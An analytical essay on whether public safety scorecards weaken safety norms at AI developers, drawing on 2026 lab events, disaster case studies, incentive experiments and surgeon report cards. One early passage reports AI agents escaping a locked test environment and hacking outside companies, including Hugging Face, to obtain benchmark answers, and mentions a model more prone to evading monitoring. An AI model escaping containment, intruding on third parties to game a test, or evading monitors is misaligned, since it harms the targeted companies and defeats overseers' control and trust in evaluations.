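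Coxon had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, so the concern isn't confined to people in safety roles. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. The colleague's reply is arguably better evidence of a norm than the resignation, since it suggests people at Anthropic could say such things openly.

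A resignation also takes a careful person out of the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about governance, as ABC15 noted in a report on other departures in 2026. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until May 2024, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. OpenAI's safety norms could therefore weaken through turnover even if no individual came to care less, so a researcher looking for crowding out would have to follow the same people over time rather than compare staff averages.

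Staff have also opposed their executives on military work. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on AI use. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that act without human control. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The dispute was more about acceptable uses than about model testing, but employees who signed the letter were disagreeing with their employer, and Anthropic's refusal also had negative consequences for the company.

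### Disclosures and delays

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them.

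OpenAI deserves some credit for saying publicly that its models were responsible. But according to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. OpenAI couldn't count on the intrusion staying secret, so the disclosure was at best partly voluntary. OpenAI's decision to bring in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is better evidence that it is willing to hear bad news. METR published a detailed report in late August.

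Other incidents may have stayed private. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions about its agents. The office cited researchers who suggested that OpenAI had known by June about the hijacking of a German website, and asked when the company learned that agents might have used other sites and why it had not disclosed this. These questions don't establish what OpenAI knew. The office also asked about OpenAI's acknowledgment that its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. OpenAI released the model anyway. A safety culture includes both admitting hazards and acting adequately on them, and outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

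Delays are harder to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own model training, and OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved. OpenAI took these seemingly responsible steps after a serious breach had put it under scrutiny. The US government prompted other interruptions that summer. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Such delays reveal little about what the companies would have done on their own.

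In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated news summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety work through a company can lead everyone to share responsibility for it, or leave no one responsible. The change is concerning, but it is hard to say more without knowing who inherited the team's authority.

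### The OpenAI dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to spot misbehaviour.

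OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons.

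In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers and believed that senior people supported his work.

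In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she was given this access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, including on a safety team, and legitimate reasons not to publish the details. But the effect on the remaining staff depends mostly on what they believe happened. Even if OpenAI had sound grounds for all three decisions, staff who can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals may, out of caution, avoid anything similar, such as frank conversations with an outside evaluator.

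The letter is also evidence that OpenAI had safety norms to lose. Korbak and colleagues write that until the dismissals they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They have an obvious interest in making the company look better before the dismissals than after, and other former staff remember OpenAI differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can tolerate internal argument while discouraging publication.

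The most interesting detail for the crowding-out argument is that the three welcomed outside scrutiny. They list OpenAI's work with external auditors among their "proudest achievements" and urge the company to keep giving auditors access. In Frey and Jegen's terms, they found the scrutiny supportive rather than controlling. But METR worked with them on a specific incident, which is very different from a non-profit giving their employer a C.

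### Calls for caution from executives

Some executives say they share their staff's concern. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But an executive can call for a slowdown without giving up much, and Anthropic has retreated from its own pledge to pause unilaterally. Neither the call nor the retreat is strong evidence about whether an engineer there would report a flawed test, because a company can pursue a dangerous plan even when its employees are conscientious.

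### Drifting towards failure while following procedure

Safety norms can also decay without a firing or an open dispute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called one such process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they see the departure as normal.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to the same process. They say a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift takes place inside the procedures. Nobody has to knowingly accept the danger, since the people approving each step may sincerely believe it is safe.

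They identify four causes. Pressure to deliver shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait. People treat past success as proof of safety. Hierarchy and the division of labour keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. Outside overseers gradually become too close to the organisations they oversee.

*Challenger* illustrates the first two causes. For years, engineers had recorded erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the next approval easier. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather the next morning. NASA's schedule had already slipped several times, and the engineers had to show that a launch would be unsafe, whereas the earlier requirement had been to show that it was safe. They could not stop the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight,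 killing all seven astronauts.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the main problem was that information wasn't passed on. Operators were used to improvising fixes for small anomalies without systematically reporting or analysing them. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings. The operators had not been trained for that combination of faults. They misunderstood the reactor's condition when they made important decisions, and the reactor partly melted down.

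The Boeing 737 MAX shows how oversight can fail when it loses its independence. Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. Larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, the company gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Faulty sensor readings led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited MCAS's good record in a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

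The *Challenger* and Boeing cases fit the claim about following procedure better than Three Mile Island does. At Three Mile Island, daily practice had moved a long way from the written procedures, so a strict inspector might have caught the problem. In the other two cases, the Thiokol and FAA engineers had intact safety norms. They saw a danger and objected, but they lacked the authority to prevail. If AI developers fail in the same way, strengthening their engineers' safety norms will not be enough.

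The comparison also doesn't prove that AI developers are drifting. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so the cases show how drift can happen but not how often it ends in disaster. They acknowledge that organisations learning under difficult conditions might also lose safety researchers and revise their policies repeatedly. AI developers also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Still, they cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail that found signs of drift in every industry, so it would be surprising if AI companies were immune.

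A scorecard could miss such drift, or even add to the false assurance if managers took a good grade or benchmark result as proof of safety. That would be harmful, but it would not be crowding out, because the engineers might care about safety as much as ever and be wrong about how safe their model is.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Competitive pressure is a major part of Barkett and colleagues' account. It can explain a decline in safety at an AI developer even if scorecards played no part, and comments on the July letter mention it repeatedly. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever its rivals do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down.

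An example with invented numbers shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by skipping a slow safety test, whatever its rivals do. Because of its staff's norms, skipping the test would also lose it 1.2 units through arguments, resignations and guilt, so it runs the test. If a scorecard weakens the norms by a quarter, the loss falls to 0.9 and the company skips the test. The company also skips the test if its staff care as much as before but stronger competition raises the gain to 1.5. An outsider sees the same skipped test in both cases.

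Timing helps a little in working out what scorecards caused. Kokotajlo's complaint about OpenAI appeared in August 2024, before the Future of Life Institute had published its first safety index, so those grades can't have caused what he described. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking more systematically, by lining up successive versions of companies' safety policies with outside events. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves would suggest drift. A researcher could add the publication dates of scorecards to the timeline. However, rivals now release models so often that almost any policy change will come shortly after a release.

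Comparing graded companies with ungraded ones has another flaw. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the quality of their models, so the graded companies also face the fiercest competition. Lower safety standards among them could be caused by competition, the grades, or both. A convincing study would need companies under similar commercial pressure that began to receive grades at different times, and would have to measure how their staff behaved before and after the grading began.

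### Where there is most to lose

Given the letters and resignations, at least some people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta probably have safety norms that a badly designed scorecard could weaken. These norms are probably stronger at some companies than at others. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent from the signatories. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may overstate the difference in conviction, because Anthropic employees were following their chief executive's example. But worried researchers have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which would tend to produce a real difference.

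If scoring weakened every developer's safety norms by the same proportion, the developers with the strongest norms would lose the most. The same scorecard could therefore make one developer safer and another less safe, and an industry average would hide both effects.

Motivation to work on safety can also differ within a company. Executives control budgets and release dates, so reputational pressure must influence them to change much. They may respond by setting targets for the safety team, whose members may already be doing the work because they think it matters. Those employees have the most motivation to lose, and they may have had the least say in the decisions that led to the bad grade.

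## Experiments on rewards, fines and control

The argument's second premise is that being scored weakens people's own reasons for acting safely. No one has tested this on AI engineers, but psychologists and economists have tested a simpler version on individuals for more than fifty years. They introduce a reward, a fine or a rule and watch what people do. In the more informative experiments, they then remove it, which helps to show whether people have lost the norm or only shifted their effort.

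### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known experiment took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the parents' contract had no clause about lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals at all ten centres for four weeks. Six centres chosen at random then put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. After twelve weeks of fines, the six centres cancelled them without explanation, and the researchers kept recording late arrivals for another four weeks.

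The fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) was small compared with the 1,400 shekels a month that parents paid in fees, and less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who stayed late.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
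| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, with a further rise too small to be statistically significant. A centre with a fine had about 34 children, so parents made roughly 168 pickups in a five-day week. The share of late pickups rose from about 5 percent to 11 percent. That is a large increase, but even at the end, when parents were no longer fined for being late, they were on time for eight pickups out of nine. The fine had not removed whatever kept most parents punctual.

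The rise also took several weeks. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals, fewer than before, although the comparison centres also had few that week. The average then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. Anyone who evaluated the fine after one week would have found no increase in late arrivals.

The explanation of this study's result that Gneezy and Rustichini work out in most detail is that the fine gave parents information about how the owner would respond to lateness. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. The owner might do nothing, or she might expel the child. Once she introduced a fine of 10 shekels, they had reason to believe that this was the worst she would do. This explanation doesn't involve conscience, although many people cite the study as proof that fines crowd out conscience.

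To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and he thinks each late arrival carries a 1 in 100 chance of expulsion, which would be as bad for him as losing 2,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. When the fine appears, he stops worrying about expulsion. Being late now costs him 10 shekels, which is less than 15, so he comes late. After the owner cancels the fine, being late costs him nothing and he still knows that she is lenient, so he keeps coming late. Perfectly selfish parents would therefore behave as the parents in Haifa did. Their lateness would also increase slowly at first, as it did there, while they tested how much the centre would tolerate.

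Gneezy and Rustichini's other main explanation is closer to crowding out. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This explains the increase in lateness but not, by itself, the last four weeks. If the extra time was a kindness again, parents should have become more careful again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and they conclude that their data can't refute either explanation.

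The right response for AI developers depends on which explanation is correct. If a fine or a bad grade makes staff care less about safety, the remedy is to grade more gently or not at all. If it only shows executives how little will happen to them, the remedy is a heavier consequence or one they can't predict. When a company gets an F and its customers and investors carry on as before, its executives learn, much as the parents did, that the penalty is small.

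In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini report that they repeated the experiment, again with six centres that introduced a 10-shekel fine and four that didn't. They let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone the managers to ask about the study. Late arrivals rose again under the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The study also tracked individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This is some evidence against the idea that the most conscientious people have the most motivation to lose. The parents who changed most had apparently been the least restrained, though they may also have had the least flexible jobs.

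Unlike the real parents in Haifa, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, expected to be late less often under a fine when they answered questions as if they were day-care parents. Their answers returned to the starting level once the imaginary fine ended, with very little sign that it had displaced social motives. Answers about not reporting income for tax followed much the same pattern. A survey is weaker evidence than a record of real parents, since people may not foresee how a fine will change their habits. But the increase in Haifa was found by one pair of researchers, in one city, with one size of fine. It is good evidence that a small penalty can make the penalised behaviour more common, but weak evidence that this happens because people stop caring.

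### Control as a sign of distrust

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld used a laboratory game to study how people react to being controlled. One student, the agent, received 120 points and could pass some of them to another student, the principal, who received two points for each point passed. Before the agent decided, the principal could either set a minimum transfer or let her choose freely. A selfish agent would pass exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always set a minimum.

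| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given by free agents | Average given by controlled agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 cut the average transfer by half. Many agents gave much less than they would have given freely, and the few points that selfish agents were forced to give didn't make up for it. A minimum of 20 roughly broke even because it forced selfish agents to give a substantial amount. Agents often explained that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules of the experiment, not the principal, set a minimum of 10. Agents then gave considerably more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum. Much of their resentment was therefore about the principal's choice to restrict them, not the restriction itself.

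Later experiments found smaller losses. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (*Hidden costs of control*, 2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in all. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of forcing selfish agents to contribute.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about motivation in imaginary workplaces. The answers did resemble the original ones, with strong objections to control. The researchers suspected that people object more readily when objecting doesn't reduce their earnings. So they ran the game with another 228 students, who received the same flat fee whatever they did, and the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits.

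So people exaggerate their dislike of control when nothing is at stake, while the survey respondents who imagined being late for day care may have underestimated the effect of a fine. Both results make it hard to trust a survey that asks AI engineers whether a scorecard would demotivate them. An engineer risks nothing by saying that grades insult her professionalism, and she can still test models as carefully as before.

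### What the reviews of many experiments found

There are hundreds of experiments on this subject, and any single one can mislead. Psychologists have mostly studied enjoyable tasks. In a typical experiment, some participants receive a reward for solving interesting puzzles and others solve them without one. The experimenter then leaves them alone, with no reward on offer, and measures how long they keep working on the puzzles. Psychologists call this measure free-choice motivation.

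*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of how rewards affect free-choice motivation, meaning people's persistence at a task when they are free to stop. Rewards for simply doing a task lowered it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another. If persistence follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means the average rewarded person gives up sooner than about two thirds of unrewarded people.

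Participants' own reports of interest fell less, by around 0.15 for the first two kinds of reward, and the summary of results lists no significant fall for rewards that depended on doing well. Positive feedback instead raised free-choice motivation by 0.33 and reported interest by 0.31. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students, so the harm may also be smaller for engineers.

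The finding about feedback matters as much for scorecards as the finding about rewards, because reviewers offer comments and no money. Specific praise may make a safety team more motivated. But we can't infer from the result for positive feedback how an F affects people who thought they were doing good work.

Enjoying a task also isn't the same as doing it well. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reviewed forty years of research in schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people. Intrinsically motivated people performed better whether or not they also received incentives. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. A developer could easily use a bonus to get its staff to run more tests before a launch. But noticing that the search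 tool was off during a test is a matter of quality, and probably depends more on whether the tester cares about the work than on a bonus.

Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when incentives depended directly on performance. They describe this as a crowding-out pattern, but it can arise even if no one's intrinsic motivation falls. If a bonus persuades bored workers to work hard, they will perform more like workers who are intrinsically motivated.

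Another problem is that researchers and journals prefer striking results. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) notes that none of the earlier reviews in psychology corrected for this. It also cites a survey of 82 papers on related questions in which the typical experiment had only 15 people per condition. With two groups of 15, a difference has to reach about three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.40 standard deviations, most such experiments will miss it, and those that detect it will report an effect nearly twice as large. If mainly the experiments that detect an effect are published, the published average will be too high. The figures in the 1999 review may therefore be exaggerated, although nobody can say by how much without redoing the analysis.

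Cala and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 1,568 estimates from 44 studies of economics experiments on whether money improves performance. After correction, financial incentives had zero or tiny effects in field experiments for every kind of task and reward they examined. In laboratory experiments, the correlation between incentives and performance was 0.07, which means that incentives accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in performance.

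On average, money barely improves performance, contrary to what defenders of bonuses expected. The result isn't clear evidence of crowding out either, because the average would be the same whether the benefits of money and the damage to motivation cancel out or both are small. Cala and colleagues also suggest that the reward may distract people, or that the experiments measured performance badly. They studied performance and not motivation, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

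### What remains after incentives end

Two publications from 2025 reach conflicting conclusions about lasting effects. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments with 500 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. One student, acting as an employer, offered another a wage and stated how much effort she wanted. If he accepted, he chose an effort from 1 to 20. Each unit earned the employer 35, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. The worker kept the wage whatever he chose, so a selfish worker would choose 1, and any effort above that was voluntary.

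In some phases, the employer could also set a fine of up to 80 for missing the requested effort or a bonus of up to 80 for reaching it. An effort of 12 costs the worker 7 × 12 − 7 = 77, which is less than the 80 at stake, but an effort of 13 costs 84. Incentives could therefore secure an effort of 12 at most, and the remaining 8 units depended on goodwill.

After the incentives ended, workers made less effort than workers at the same stage who had never had any.

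| Average effort in a phase without incentives | After a phase with incentives | With no incentives at any stage |
|---|---|---|
| New partner each round, incentives from the start | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| New partner each round, trust before incentives | 2.98 | 4.15 |
| Same partner throughout, trust before incentives | 12.55 | 16.91 |

The incentives raised effort somewhat while they lasted. Among students who changed partners, average effort was 6.29 when the experiment began with incentives and 4.51 when it began without them. But when the incentives ended, effort fell almost to the minimum. An earlier phase of trust roughly halved the later loss, and the remaining difference of about 1.2 units could be due to chance.

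Among pairs who stayed together, effort after the incentives ended was about the same as before they began. Pairs who never had incentives learned to trust each other more, and their effort kept rising. A researcher who compared the first group only with its own past would have missed this loss. Comparing an AI developer's safety work before and after a scorecard could likewise miss harm if the company's norms would otherwise have grown stronger.

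Gächter and colleagues also found that most of the decline came from the employers, who came to expect less after seeing how workers behaved under incentives and so offered lower wages. More workers chose the minimum, but those who still gave more responded to a generous wage as strongly as before. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a director who manages her safety team by its indicators for two years and then no longer trusts it with an open-ended budget. The team could lose the chance to do careful work even if it still wanted to.

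In the incentive phases, when the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three quarters of workers chose exactly the effort that paid best, and almost no one went beyond it. Without incentives, some students had willingly given 15 or 20. Critics fear that developers would likewise treat a list of 37 indicators as the most they need to do. The experiment had only one kind of effort, so it can't show whether people would also neglect an unmeasured task.

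The conflicting evidence comes from conservation, where governments and charities pay farmers and fishers to protect forests and other natural resources. Critics worry that people will protect these resources less once the payments stop. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined 16 experiments in which 2,894 actual users of such resources made 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation while they lasted. After they ended, people on average conserved no less than they would have without them. The researchers warn, however, that the design of the experiments makes it uncertain how far this result applies elsewhere. Monash University's summary of the work, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, notes that many of the experiments were short.

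*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in western Uganda with a much longer follow-up. A programme had paid landowners in some villages for two years to preserve forest and plant native trees. Six years after the last payment, the researchers let 753 landowners choose a free package of tree seedlings. Eucalyptus grows fast and earns money sooner, while native trees are better for soil and groundwater. Landowners chose packages with an average of 61 percent native seedlings in villages where the programme had offered payments and 58 percent in the other villages. The difference was not statistically significant, and scores for intrinsic motivation were almost identical.

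The Ugandan trial is unusually good evidence because it involved real livelihoods and allowed years for any damage to appear. But nobody measured the landowners' motivation before the programme began. Landowners in the paid villages were also less likely to say they had planted any trees in the past year (31 percent against 40 percent), although the difference disappeared for native trees. Choosing free seedlings is a narrower test than deciding whether to leave a forest standing when a buyer offers money for the timber.

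The two bodies of evidence may disagree partly because an employer in the St. Gallen experiments could react to disappointing workers by cutting wages, and these cuts caused much of the loss. In most of the conservation experiments, resource users dealt with one another or decided alone, so no employer could withdraw trust. The incentives also had different meanings. The students faced a demand, with money attached, from someone who could have trusted them instead, whereas the landowners were paid for doing something useful, and few of them had reason to see the programme as an insult.

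If this is right, how a company's managers respond to a scorecard may matter more than the scorecard. But the explanation is partly a guess, because the studies also differ in country, stakes and participants, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

### When crowding out is more likely

Incentives can crowd out motivation only in people who have some to begin with, and this condition probably has the strongest evidence. Monash University reports that payments had the largest effect on people who had been conserving least. The second day-care study complicates this, since the least punctual families reacted worst to the fine, but that may have been more because they learned the owner was lenient than because their conscience weakened.

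A loss of autonomy also seems to matter. *Motivational Crowding in Payments for Ecosystem Service Schemes*, a systematic review of conservation programmes, found signs of crowding out where participants felt that a scheme restricted their autonomy. Schemes that treated people fairly and let them make decisions could strengthen their motivation. These are correlations across about fifty cases, and well-run schemes may do many things right at once. Crowding out was associated with worse social results but not with less ecological success, which suggests that motivation can decline, at least for a time, without the outcome getting worse.

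A small incentive can work worse than none. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some students were offered no bonus, while others could earn an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those offered 0.10 did worse than every other group, including the one with no bonus. The tiny payment apparently made the task feel like a job without making it worth the effort. Larger penalties may work much better than small ones for the same reason. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centres charge a high fee that rises with the delay, and that few parents there seem to be late, though this was only a casual observation.

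This pattern doesn't support treating mild accountability as a safe compromise. A regulator who is unsure about fines might start with a small one to limit the harm, but that could weaken people's own motivation without deterring them enough to make up for it. However, the IQ test result may not apply directly to companies. Students who feel insulted by a few coins are reacting to an offer made to them personally, whereas a corporate fine reaches engineers through lawyers and budgets, if at all.

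Past experience probably matters too. The students in St. Gallen who had cooperated under trust before facing incentives lost less goodwill than those who began with incentives. By analogy, a scorecard may do less damage at a company whose safety team already has a long record of raising problems and being heard. The difference in the experiment was modest, however, and two hours in a laboratory are weak evidence about teams that have worked together for years.

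### From small payments to public grades

The experiments involve individuals, mostly students, who face small sums of money for a short time, whereas a scorecard gives a company a letter grade. Several of these differences make crowding out less likely with a scorecard.

The grade brings an engineer no money, and it comes from an outsider. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, agents minded a minimum much less when it was part of the game's rules than when the person they were dealing with had imposed it. An engineer may likewise mind a non-profit's criteria less because they apply to all nine companies. Because the whole company shares the grade, she can also see an F as a judgment of her executives, and she may even agree with it.

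Public recognition can affect motivation differently from money. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Effects of Financial and Recognition Incentives Across Work Contexts* describes an experiment by Kosfeld, Susanne Neckermann and Xiaolan Yang (2017) that compared the two. Recognition worked far better than money for work with little meaning. For meaningful work, money improved performance and simple recognition didn't. Safety work at an AI developer is surely meaningful to many who do it, so praise in a public report may add little to their effort. The experiment also suggests that money doesn't always spoil meaningful work.

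Other differences between the experiments and scorecards make the results look too reassuring. The most committed engineers can resign, an option that laboratory participants don't have. Laboratory studies also can't show how norms spread through a workplace over several years. Conservation payments reward people for doing more, whereas a bad grade shames them for doing too little. None of the reviews covers public criticism of professionals who already work hard.

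The experiments become much more relevant when managers pass the scorecard's pressure on to their staff. Suppose the head of a safety team will lose her bonus unless the company's grade for risk assessment rises from a C+ to a B by the next edition. Her employer could have trusted her but chose to offer a personal reward for a specified result, which is close to the arrangement in St. Gallen. The likely harm is that she and her team do only what the grade requires.

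On this evidence, a published grade alone probably does little to weaken an individual engineer's wish to act safely. Tying a bonus or a threat to the grade is riskier, although the better replications suggest a smaller risk than the famous experiments did. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the experience of skilled professionals whose reputations depend on published results year after year, and the closest comparison is with surgeons.

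## Report cards for surgeons and hospitals

In 1992, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons, by name. The results carried no bonuses or fines, although surgeons could gain or lose patients because of them. Like safety engineers, heart surgeons are highly trained, and most presumably cared about their patients' survival long before death rates were published. If public grades weaken professionals' own reasons for taking care, the effect ought to be visible among these surgeons.

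The report cards cover coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery.

### Observed and expected deaths

A plain death rate would punish surgeons who accept the sickest patients. So the state first estimates each patient's chance of dying, using statewide records on factors such as age, heart failure, kidney dialysis and earlier heart surgery. The sum of these chances is the surgeon's expected number of deaths, meaning roughly how many of the same patients would have died under an average surgeon in the state. In Pennsylvania, the published figure is

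risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

Here are two invented surgeons in a state where 3 percent of bypass patients die.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Observed deaths | 8 (4%) | 4 (2%) |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 3 |
| Observed / expected | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Although Surgeon B lost half as many patients as Surgeon A, B has the worse record because B's patients were much healthier. But with one fewer death, B would have matched the state average, and an average surgeon with B's patients would have four or more deaths, as B did, about a third of the time by luck alone.

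### Surgeons who learned something new

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate two reasons a Pennsylvania surgeon might improve after seeing a report card. One is money, since surgeons earn a fee for each operation and a bad rating could drive patients away. The other is the wish to perform well.

Kolstad's method relies on the fact that surgeons could count their own patients' deaths but had only a rough idea of how many to expect. The news in a report card is therefore the difference between a surgeon's unadjusted death rate and the risk-adjusted one. Surgeon A, who knew about the 4 percent, gets good news, and Surgeon B gets bad news. In the Pennsylvania data, the size and direction of this news had almost no relation to later changes in a surgeon's number of patients, so Kolstad treated any improvement that followed the news as a response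 to something other than money.

To measure how surgeons responded to money, he used patients' actual choices to estimate how they weighed a surgeon's quality against travel distance. He then simulated how many patients each surgeon would have with and without report cards. In the simulation, surgeons who lost patients because of report cards lost an average of 1.3 per quarter, and those who gained patients gained an average of 2.5. These changes were large enough to matter, since the typical surgeon did about 30 operations a quarter.

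Kolstad's model predicts that the average risk-adjusted death rate would have fallen between 1994–95 and 2000 by 0.07 percentage points without report cards, 0.19 points if surgeons had responded only to money, and 0.52 points if they had responded only to the news in the report cards. Subtracting the 0.07 leaves 0.12 points for money and 0.45 for what he calls the intrinsic response, about four times as much. The starting rate was 3.42 percent, so money reduced the death rate by 3.5 percent and the intrinsic response by 13 percent.

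However, Kolstad uses "intrinsic" for every motive except money, including the wish to rank above one's colleagues, which he acknowledges psychologists would call extrinsic. He found that surgeons responded mostly to something other than income, but this doesn't show that conscience was the reason. The report cards were public, so some surgeons may have responded out of embarrassment.

Luck also complicates the result, because a surgeon with an unusually bad record has probably been unlucky as well as below average, and will tend to improve even without a report card. When Kolstad took earlier records into account, the extra improvement among surgeons who got the worst news shrank from about 2.5 percentage points to about 0.6. Surgeons who got good news improved too, which would fit the experiments on positive feedback, but that result also weakened after the adjustment, and the evidence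 for it is weaker than the evidence for bad news.

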